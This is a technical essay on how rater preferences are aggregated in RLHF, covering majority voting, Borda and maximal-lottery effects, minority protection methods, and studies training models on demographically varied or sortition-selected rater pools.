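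## How the majority prevails when ratings are combined

Premise 4 of the argument for demographic matching is that aggregation and training carry the pool's values into the model without serious distortion. This premise can be false even when the pool matches its population perfectly, because a group's share of the raters may not equal its share of the influence on the model.

Suppose that 80% of a population belong to one religious group and 20% to another, and that users often ask a chatbot for jokes about the smaller group's rituals. Answer A tells a joke and answer B politely declines. For simplicity, assume that everyone in the larger group prefers A and everyone in the smaller group prefers B. The developer recruits a large pool of raters with the same 80/20 split.

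If one randomly drawn rater judges each request, B wins 20% of the time, which is exactly proportional. But developers often collect several judgements per item to guard against careless clicks, and record only the majority's verdict. With three raters, B wins only if at least two of them come from the smaller group, and the probability of that is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The smaller group therefore wins 10.4% of items. With five raters per item it wins 5.8%, and with eleven it wins 1.2%.

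The same arithmetic is the reason for taking votes. If the raters were looking for a factual error and each had a 20% chance of missing it, a majority vote of five would miss it only 5.8% of the time. Voting removes mistakes and minority opinions at the same rate. Removing the minority answer is useful when one answer is correct, but the raters who declined the joke had not made a mistake.

### From four to one to a million to one

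The developer can avoid this loss by keeping every judgement as a separate record. The Bradley–Terry model then has to find reward scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ that reproduce the 80/20 split:

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = 0.8, \quad \text{so} \quad r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. At this stage the scores still reflect the size of the smaller group, because anyone who knows the gap between them can calculate that 20% of raters preferred B.

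The loss happens during fine-tuning. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained odds of A over B are $e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty β | Odds of A over B | How often the model gives B |
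|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about once in a million answers |

The same ratings can thus give the smaller group more than its share, exactly its share or almost nothing, depending on the β that the developer sets. If the developer also replaces individual judgements with majority verdicts, the two effects compound. Majority verdicts from three raters favour A by 8.6 to 1, and a β of 0.5 raises this to 74 to 1.

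Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the starting model matters too. If it was nine times as likely to decline as to tell a joke, then with a β of 1 the trained model will still decline 69% of the time, even though 80% of the raters wanted the joke. When they generated two answers to each prompt with the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is because of length, since the probability of a long answer is the product of many small probabilities. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model won't either, however many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

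These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, but developers usually stop training before reaching it. Stopping early weakens the effect but also leaves the model closer to its starting point, whose leanings did not come from the raters.

### Strength of feeling

Suppose each person in the larger group gains 1 unit of satisfaction from the joke, each person in the smaller group loses 10, and a polite refusal leaves everyone at 0. The joke changes average satisfaction by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, yet pairwise votes favour it by 80 to 20. If each person in the smaller group lost only 0.1, average satisfaction would rise by 0.78, but no one's vote would change.

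Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that uses only which answer each person preferred can always rank answers by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

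Combined ratings carry very little information about how strongly raters feel, even though raters presumably make fewer mistaken clicks when they care more. If each person's clicks follow the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the larger group choose the joke 73% of the time and members of the smaller group almost never do, so the pool as a whole favours the joke by 58 to 42. If the smaller group lost 1 instead of 10, the split would be 64 to 36. The joke wins in both cases, and making the harm ten times worse lowers its share by only six points.

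*The Sign Estimator*, a 2025 paper, shows that fitting one reward function to everybody's choices weights each person's preferences by how uncertain her choices are. If a rater chooses an answer with probability $p$, the weight on that comparison is $p(1-p)$. A rater who is equally likely to choose either answer gets a weight of 0.25, and one who chooses the same answer 99% of the time gets about 0.01, so the indifferent rater counts about 25 times as much.

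A developer could ask raters for more information. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), one comparison from each person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two passionate camps, but two can, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to decide also provides some information. Numerical scores are more direct, and fitting the average of honest scores would give the joke its −1.2. But people use scales differently, and a rater who learns that strong feelings count for more has a reason to exaggerate hers.

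### The Borda count

With two answers, pooled comparisons favour whichever one the majority prefers. With more than two they may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed it for elections. The Borda count of an answer $y$ is its average success against the other candidates:

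$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } y')$$

where $y'$ stands for each candidate response in turn and $P$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to it.

Training adjusts each answer's score until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

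Suppose the raters who judge the jokes also see four poor answers, such as an off-topic reply and a garbled sentence. The larger group ranks the joke first and the polite refusal second. The smaller group ranks the refusal first and the joke last. The joke beats each of its five rivals with 80% support, so its Borda count is 80%. The refusal gets 20% against the joke but 100% against each of the four poor answers, for an average of 84%. The reward model therefore scores the refusal higher, although four in five raters prefer the joke.

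If the developer had recorded majority verdicts instead, the joke would have ranked first. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent systems have used majority labels, and that a reward model fitted to them ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts the majority contests each answer wins. The joke wins all five of its contests and the refusal wins four.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, confirmed in a small experiment that training can overrule a majority in this way. They simulated a population in which three people in five preferred blue to red and red to green, while the other two preferred red to green and green to blue. They trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 comparisons to name a favourite colour. With standard RLHF it almost always answered red, though most of the population put blue first. When they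 removed green from the comparisons, it almost always answered blue, even though nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

Pooled training is therefore not simply majority rule. The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to, which can protect a minority, as it does with the six answers to the joke request. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The protection also depends on which other answers are on the list. With only four answers, the joke would have won again. Language models also tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases compared can affect the scores.

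The Borda count also rewards raters for misreporting their preferences. If the larger group had pretended to like the polite refusal least, the refusal's Borda count would have fallen to 20% and the joke would have won.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all answers, so raising one score may raise others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. The examples are contrived, but they show that a voting rule that works well in theory may not work well in a trained model.

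### Changing the pool or the labels

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility theorems for cases where a sample of people and issues stands in for a whole population, as in a rater pool. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, but concludes that no method of combining different preferences is neutral between values. Each proposed method for protecting minorities contains a judgement about who deserves how much influence.

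The simplest option is to oversample the smaller group. If it supplies half the raters, the two answers get equal scores, and a model that started out giving each answer half the time continues to do so. Each rater from the smaller group then counts four times as much as one from the larger group. A developer who wanted the model to tell the joke exactly 80% of the time would need the smaller group to make up a third of the pool with a β of 0.5, but 46.5% with a β of 0.1. At that low penalty, the result is very sensitive to the group's share of the pool. If the share reached 55%, refusals would outnumber jokes by about seven to one. The developer also has to decide which minorities to oversample, and a group that needs extra weight on religious jokes may be in the majority on energy policy.

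Another option is to keep the disagreement in the reward model. In the distributional preference learning that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each answer gets a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version learns an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts that raters will prefer A to B with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

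where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An 80/20 split fixes the fraction at 0.84, which could mean a small gap with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot. The method has to use comparisons with other answers to tell these apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The method had detected a conflict that nobody had labelled, though it was between two sets of instructions, not two social groups.

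A developer who knows that people disagree must still decide what the model should do. A cautious developer could judge each answer by the bottom 1% of its scores. The joke would then score about −10 and the refusal 0, so the model would always decline. But any group larger than 1% of the population could block an answer by disliking it enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

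It may also help to ask raters which answers they would accept, not just which they like best. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts it examined, training towards a single winner would discard at least one other answer with majority support. If half of the larger group would accept a polite refusal, so would 60% of the whole population, but a forced choice between the two answers would not show this. Choosing answers by acceptability assumes that an answer most people would accept may be good enough, even if most of them would have preferred another.

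Jury learning, which the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves the decision to a later stage. Developers train a model to predict how each rater would judge an item. They then specify the makeup of a jury, and the system draws raters who fit it, predicts their judgements and combines them into a verdict. A jury of twelve drawn at random from the 80/20 pool would have a majority from the smaller group about 0.4% of the time. If the developer reserves seven seats for the smaller group whenever a user requests a joke about that group, the model always declines.

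A jury's advantage is that anyone can see and dispute the weighting. But somebody has to choose how many seats each group gets, and that choice determines the result. The method also needs accurate predictions of what individuals think, and demographic information barely improves these for raters whose past judgements the model hasn't seen. The predictions may be worst for minority raters, for whom they matter most. The 2026 paper on personalised preferences cites evidence that models systematically mispredict these raters even when they predict the majority well.

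### Changing what training aims for

Xiao and colleagues want a model to give each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. They replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Under the best solution, each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, so the model tells the joke 80% of the time whatever its starting point.

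On its own, the bonus also encourages nonsense, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than meaningful ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to answers that the starting model considers likely enough, which brings back some of that model's influence. Their method reduced the measured distance between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. With β at 0.1, Llama-2-7B's answers also grew from an average of 131 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 207 and 256.

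Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, reach proportionality in another way. They find each answer's lowest vote share in any pairwise contest. If an answer gets only 20% against some rival, no more than 20% of people can have it as their favourite. The model then gives each answer in proportion to this upper limit. In the joke example the limits are 80% and 20%, so the result is 80/20 again. With more answers the limits are looser, and they prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can always be exactly proportional.

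They also prove that proportionality is incompatible with always choosing a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every rival in a majority vote. The joke is a Condorcet winner, so a system that always chose one would tell it every time, while a proportional system would sometimes refuse. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random film 78% of the time, but some groups' favourites had no chance of being recommended. The most proportional version guaranteed each group at least 49% of its fair share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time.

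The loss was smaller when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on requests where people might want different styles of answer. The guaranteed share rose from 38% with DPO to 50%, while the model's win rate against the original model fell from 85% to 84%. However, the language model GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and sorted the answers into groups, so the test involved no human disagreement.

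Proportional rules assume that every first preference deserves its share of the output. This is more attractive for film recommendations than for the jokes, because members of the smaller group would still see such a joke in four out of five answers. A view held by 5% of people would appear in 5% of answers, however cruel or false it was. Users would also get different moral advice on different days without knowing why.

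A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to answers so that no other answer or mixture would beat it on average in pairwise votes. It mixes answers only when majority opinion has no clear winner. If three people rank red, green and blue in a circle, so that each colour loses to another by two votes to one, the lottery gives each colour a third of the time. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated this case, a method that approximates maximal lotteries gave each colour about 33% of the time, while standard RLHF produced green every time, although the votes didn't favour it. In their five-voter example, the lottery gave blue whether or not green was an option.

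But for the 80/20 population, the maximal lottery gives telling the joke a probability of 100%. The lottery corrects some oddities of the Borda count by following majority preferences more closely, so a permanent minority never gets the outcome it prefers.

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that approximates maximal lotteries, has a better guarantee about average satisfaction than RLHF and DPO. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction possible and the average satisfaction a method produces. This ratio rises as raters choose their preferred answers more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Under Nash learning, it grows about half as fast as the minimum for RLHF and DPO, and no method using the same data can do better. When training penalizes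 moving away from the starting model, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially or have no limit.

A more direct way to protect a minority is to judge a model by its least satisfied group. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 methods by Chakraborty and others and by Ramesh and others that train models towards this goal. If a group's satisfaction is how often it gets the answer it prefers, the model does best by this standard when it tells the joke half the time and declines half the time. Group size doesn't affect the result, so if 1% of the population wanted a different answer from these two, the model would have to give that answer a third of the time.

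The result therefore depends on how the groups are defined, and the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to. A small group also supplies few ratings, so its preferences are hard to learn. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning a representation that the groups share, and compares the results with maximin training as the minority's share of the data varies. If the developer also counts strength of feeling, the worst-off group is always the one that loses 10, and the model never tells the joke.

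*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between the majority and the worst-off group. Its method chooses among finished models, with an adjustable limit on how far each group's weight may move from its actual share. In the joke example, nothing changes until the limit allows the smaller group's weight to exceed 50%. The share of refusals then rises gradually, reaching half when any weights are allowed.

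They tested this on LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious version spread its choice across four models, and did better for the worst-served language group but modestly worse for the best-served groups. The pattern was similar when they grouped HUMAINE's participants by ethnicity. Real groups' preferences overlap far more than those of the two groups in the joke example, so protecting a minority may often hurt the majority less than the example suggests.

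### A model for each group

Giving each group of raters its own reward model can serve them better than combining their ratings in one. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared a single reward model with separate ones for three clusters of raters. With separate models, accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

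This is weak evidence. The 60 raters were simulated, differing over whether answers should be short, detailed or technical, and the researchers trained no language model on the results. They call one group the majority, although each group had 20 raters. The single reward model also did worse than chance, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

Separate models suit questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be, but they suit the jokes less well. The smaller group presumably objects to more than its own members seeing the jokes, and a separate model would still give the larger group as many as it wants. Some answers also have to be the same for everyone. For example, a school that uses a chatbot to answer parents' questions about religious dress needs one policy. Giving each group its own model means judging that each group can settle the question for itself, which is often what the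 groups disagree about.

### The case for the majority

If the model always tells the joke, 80% of people get the answer they prefer. If it tells the joke 80% of the time, the figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

| Method | How often the model tells the joke | People who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, or pooled RLHF with a β of 0.1 | always or almost always | 80% |
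| Proportional rule, or pooled RLHF with a β of 1 | 80% | 68% |
| Maximin, or a pool with equal numbers from each group | 50% | 50% |
| A model for each group | always for the larger group, never for the smaller | 100% |

As long as everyone shares one model, changing an answer to suit the minority disappoints four people for every one it pleases. Anyone who thinks the minority should prevail has to explain why its members' preferences deserve more weight.

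Majority rule also has a claim to fairness. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option in advance and lets a single changed vote break a tie. His proof excludes giving extra votes to a minority. It covers only rules that pick an option or declare a tie, so it still allows for lotteries that treat voters alike by giving each option a chance proportional to its votes. With two options, voters cannot gain under majority rule by lying about which they prefer, whereas rules that respond to strength of feeling reward exaggeration.

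Minorities are not always vulnerable or right. The same 20% could be people who want a chatbot to deny that smoking causes cancer. Every mechanism that protects the smaller religious group would give these people more influence too, because a rule based only on numbers cannot distinguish between the two groups.

The joke example makes majority rule look bad because the same people lose every time. Suppose instead that each question divides the population 80 to 20, but the 20% are different people each time. Everyone then gets their preferred answer on about 80% of questions, and it is reasonable to accept being outvoted now and then in order to live with others. When one group is always the 20%, its members never get their preferred answer, yet the average over the whole population is still 80%. In a milder version of this in the PRISM experiment, a group of white raters chose a model that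 did well on average but left non-white people worse off. Political systems commonly protect permanent minorities by guaranteeing some rights that a majority vote cannot override, but a rater pool cannot do this for itself.

A developer can tell whether the same groups are repeatedly outvoted if it keeps each rater's judgements and knows which groups the rater belongs to. It can then count how often each group's preferred answer loses across many topics. A developer that keeps only the majority labels cannot make this count.

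## What changes when a model is trained on a representative pool

The formulas for aggregation predict how a given mix of raters should affect a model, but they assume unlimited data and training that reaches its best solution. Few researchers have tested these predictions by training models on different pools and comparing their behavior. Such a test needs a separate training run for each pool and a dataset that records who gave each rating, which few public datasets do.

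### Models trained on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, some of them openly hostile to women. The answers came from an open model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the answers varied in outlook. All participants rated answers from the same set of 1,761, so differences between groups could not arise from raters choosing different topics, as they could in PRISM.

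The participants rated how toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, and helpful each answer was on a five-point scale. They had a short definition of each quality but no detailed rules, which left plenty of room for their own views. When several people rated the same answer on the same quality, they gave different scores about 85% of the time.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. That figure refers to odds, so the difference in probability is smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, an otherwise similar Black participant has a 59% chance. If a liberal has a 50% chance of calling it emotionally aware, an otherwise similar conservative has a 56% chance.

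The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They used DPO and repeated the experiment with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used in training | Compared with | Quality scored | Average difference |
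|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' | Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Ali and colleagues describe these differences as three to five percentage points. All three were statistically significant, and none extended to the other quality. For example, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's. This is direct evidence that a pool's composition can affect a trained model, and the argument for demographic matching depends on that effect.

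However, the experiment compared an all-male pool with an all-female one, and developers who balance a pool rarely change it that much. If the effect is proportional to the pool's makeup, moving from 60% men to 50% would lower the toxicity score by a tenth of 0.035, or about a third of a percentage point.

The evidence also comes from only 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Using seven models shows that the result is not specific to one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same 138 people, and a different group might have led to a different result.

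Ali and colleagues call the differences improvements, which is harder to justify. Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups probably apply the term differently. GPT-4o-mini applies a single standard. If that standard is closer to White participants' standard, a model that has faithfully learned Black participants' standard will score lower as a result. This is a realistic worry because, in Occhipinti and colleagues' study of simulated raters, language models given no demographic profile came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people.

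Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. That makes the scores more credible as a measure of what the experts consider emotional awareness, but it doesn't show which model Black users would prefer. Researchers would have to test that by asking new Black participants to compare the models without knowing which was which.

### Disagreement, rating scales and training methods

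Ali and colleagues also varied how they used the ratings while keeping the raters the same. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each model with the untrained one.

| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
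| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while methods that give each answer a single label leave at most 1,761 labels. Since raters disagreed in 85% of cases, the unanimous version probably had only a few hundred labels, which may explain its poor result. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unless majority voting lost many answers because no score had a majority, the amount of data can't be the full explanation. Another factor may be that one dissenting rater out of three changes the average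 but not the majority verdict.

Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that the minority is better represented. Some dissenters will think the majority takes offence too quickly, and a model that followed them would be more permissive. The result suggests that detailed labels teach a model more about toxicity than coarse ones do, but it doesn't show that the people who disagreed had any particular influence.

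The results for rating scales support this reading. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to three points, toxicity fell by 0.225 instead of 0.242. With a binary scale, which left out neutral ratings, it fell by 0.198, so the five-point scale was about 22% more effective than the binary one. The researchers used the same judgements from the same raters each time and changed only how much detail they kept.

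The training method had an even larger effect. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and learns from how each answer's score compares with the rest. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

The rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm each had a larger effect on toxicity than replacing all the male raters with women. Toxicity differed by 0.035 between models trained on men's and women's ratings, 0.044 between binary and five-point scales, 0.084 between majority labels and separate ratings, and 0.139 between GRPO and DPO. On emotional awareness, by contrast, models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 0.049, more than half the 0.083 gain from DPO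 on all participants' ratings. The makeup of the rater pool may therefore matter most for qualities that people define differently.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Ali and colleagues compared pools that each came from one side of a social divide, but advocates of demographic matching want a pool that mirrors a whole population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) built such a pool from the PRISM data and trained models on it.

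Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, which is selection by lottery. They usually invite a large random sample of the public, then draw a panel from those who volunteer. Because some kinds of people volunteer more than others, they set quotas that every possible panel must meet. Sana and colleagues treated PRISM's raters as the volunteers. They had usable comparisons from 1,394 people and wanted a panel that resembled American adults.

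The panel had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that makes up 20% of American adults would get between 18% and 22% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all these limits had only 145 of the 1,394 raters, which shows how far the whole pool was from resembling the United States.

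Many panels of 145 can satisfy the quotas, and the lottery decides among them. Its design affects each rater's chance of selection. Suppose a pool has two religious and four non-religious raters, and a panel needs one of each. A procedure that always picked the same pair would meet the quotas but give the other four raters no chance. Sana and colleagues use a procedure called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In this example, it gives each religious rater a chance of 1/2 and each non-religious rater a chance of 1/4.

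### Turning the lottery into weights

Training only on the panel's judgements discards everyone else's. Sana and colleagues therefore tested an alternative that keeps all the data but weights each rater by their chance of being selected in the lottery. A rater who would often be needed to fill a quota counts for more than one with many possible substitutes.

An identity links the two methods. Let $L_i$ be the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $S$ the panel, $k$ its size and $\pi_i$ the rater's chance of selection. Training on one panel minimises the average of $L_i$ over its members. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery might draw, this becomes

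$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i$$

where $n$ is the number of raters in the pool. The step is short. Rater $i$ contributes $L_i$ when she is on the panel and nothing when she is not, so her average contribution is $\pi_i L_i$. The chances of selection add up to $k$, because every panel has $k$ members, so the right-hand side is a weighted average over the whole pool.

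In the example with six raters, $k$ is 2, so each religious rater gets a weight of 1/4 and each non-religious rater a weight of 1/8. Religious raters are a third of the pool but have half the total weight, as they would on a panel.

The identity applies to the loss that training minimises, so a model trained on one particular panel may still differ considerably from one trained on the weighted average. But it provides a useful test, because both methods aim at the same demographic mix. If that mix is what improves a model, weighting should help about as much as a typical panel does, and perhaps more, since weighting uses ten times as much data.

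### Scores against an American constitution

Sana and colleagues started from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and used DPO to train one model on the panel's comparisons, one on all of PRISM with the weights, and one on all of PRISM without them. They trained a fourth on the resampled 230-person version of PRISM's American sample.

The test used a constitution of 75 rules for chatbots that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, 3,000 in all, and the five models, including the untrained one, answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

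The panel's model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons. It beat the model trained on PRISM's American sample in 57.6%. The reweighted model beat the full-pool model in 52.0%.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
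| Full pool, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same with smaller Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. It was also the same under six ways of combining the rankings, but all six used the same rankings by GPT-5.2, so they are not separate confirmations. The reweighted model's lead over the full pool grew with model size, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076. The panel's lead rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53, so the results do not fully support Sana and colleagues' claim that the advantage of panels grows with model size.

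Sana and colleagues take the results to support the view that demographic representativeness moves a model towards the public's values. The difference between their two methods is hard to reconcile with this view, since the panel gained nearly twelve points over an even contest and reweighting to the same target mix gained two. Reweighting's small gain fits the earlier finding that correcting a lopsided pool usually moves average judgements by only a few points, but the panel's large gain needs some other explanation.

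One could reply that training with a low β magnifies slight preferences. Sana and colleagues set β at 0.1, and their models always chose the likeliest next word, which magnifies those preferences further. But the reweighted model had the same settings and gained little.

They hypothesize that LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of characteristics and treats similar people alike. But those are properties of the lottery and can't explain why the one panel it drew did so well. Once drawn, the panel is 145 people who meet the quotas, and another method that picked the same people would have produced the same training data. The weights include every rater's chance of selection under the lottery, so its fairness should help most when the weights are used.

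### Who was on the panel

Only 56 of the 145 members were in PRISM's American study group, while 27 were in the British group and 62 were from elsewhere. The quotas did not cover country of residence, so a married Christian woman in South Africa could fill a place meant to represent married Christian women in Ohio. Sana and colleagues describe this as a compromise to keep the pool large enough.

A panel with a non-American majority did better than 230 people from the American sample on rules written by Americans, which is odd if panels do well because they resemble Americans. Religion, education and marital status may matter more than nationality for these rules. PRISM's American sample was matched only on age, ethnicity and gender, so the panel had more religious members than it otherwise might have. But a difference in the number of raters, or in how training used their ratings, could also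 have produced the result.

Political affiliation was not a quota either, although it is probably among the best predictors of people's views on contested public questions. The panel could have met every target and still been much more liberal or conservative than the US population. The quotas also applied to each characteristic separately, so they did not control how many panelists were, for example, older graduates.

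### Differences in training

The models also differed in how much weight they gave each rater. In the panel and reweighted conditions, Sana and colleagues first averaged the loss for each rater, so that someone who had made 80 comparisons had no more influence than someone who had made 20, apart from the demographic weights. The full-pool model weighted every comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence. The reweighted model's 52.0% therefore reflects two changes, and some or all of the gain could come from weighting raters equally, regardless of their demographics. Training a model with equal weight per rater and no demographic weights would separate the two effects.

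The amount of repetition differed even more. Every model received 3,538 training updates, enough to go through the full pool twice or the panel's much smaller dataset about 20 times. The models' scores rise in exact order of repetition. Since the base model hadn't learned to hold a conversation, repeated training on a small set of good answers might have improved its replies on almost any rule.

Sana and colleagues checked one version of this explanation. They measured how far training had moved each model's parameters and found that the two small datasets had moved them further than the full pool had. When they retrained those two models with fewer updates so that the distances matched, the models' ranking did not change, and the panel's lead over the full pool fell only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50 rivals. The model trained on the American sample had originally moved furthest and still ranked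 below the panel. This is good evidence that the size of the change to the model doesn't explain the panel's success. But even the shortened run went through the panel's data about 12 times, compared with two for the full pool, so repetition remains a possible cause.

### A language model as examiner

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers. Sana and colleagues found that its five rankings of the same answers largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.71 for the choice of the best answer. This measures how consistent GPT-5.2 is, not whether Americans would agree with it. Sana and colleagues report no comparison with human judges and recommend human judging for future work.

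They also tested whether an answer's position in the list or its length affected the verdicts, since both are known weaknesses of language models as judges. Position had little effect. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, a preference too weak to account for the panel's 61.8%. Length could account for the reweighted model's 52.0% only if that model gave the longer answer about 77% of the time.

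It is harder to rule out that the judge, GPT-5.2, and the rater pool share a taste. A constitution written by the public contains broad rules, and the judge has to decide what counts as following them in each case. If GPT-5.2 tends to favor certain kinds of answers, a pool that happens to have similar preferences will score well on many rules, regardless of what Americans meant by them.

### The missing random panel

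The most informative comparison would be with a panel of 145 people drawn from the same pool without quotas, using the same weighting and number of passes. If that panel also beat the full pool about 60% of the time, the quotas would not explain the quota panel's advantage. A result no better than the full pool's would rule out most of the other explanations. Sana and colleagues mention random baselines once, in describing how to estimate selection probabilities, but report no results for a random panel of equal size.

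They also trained on only one panel drawn by lottery. Their confidence interval for the panel's win rate over the full pool, 60.2% to 63.4%, is narrow because it covers variation among 3,000 questions but not among panels. When Kirk and colleagues ranked models using random samples of 100 PRISM raters, the rankings were noisy, and a panel of 145 is not much larger. Another panel that met every quota might have won 55% or 65% of the time.

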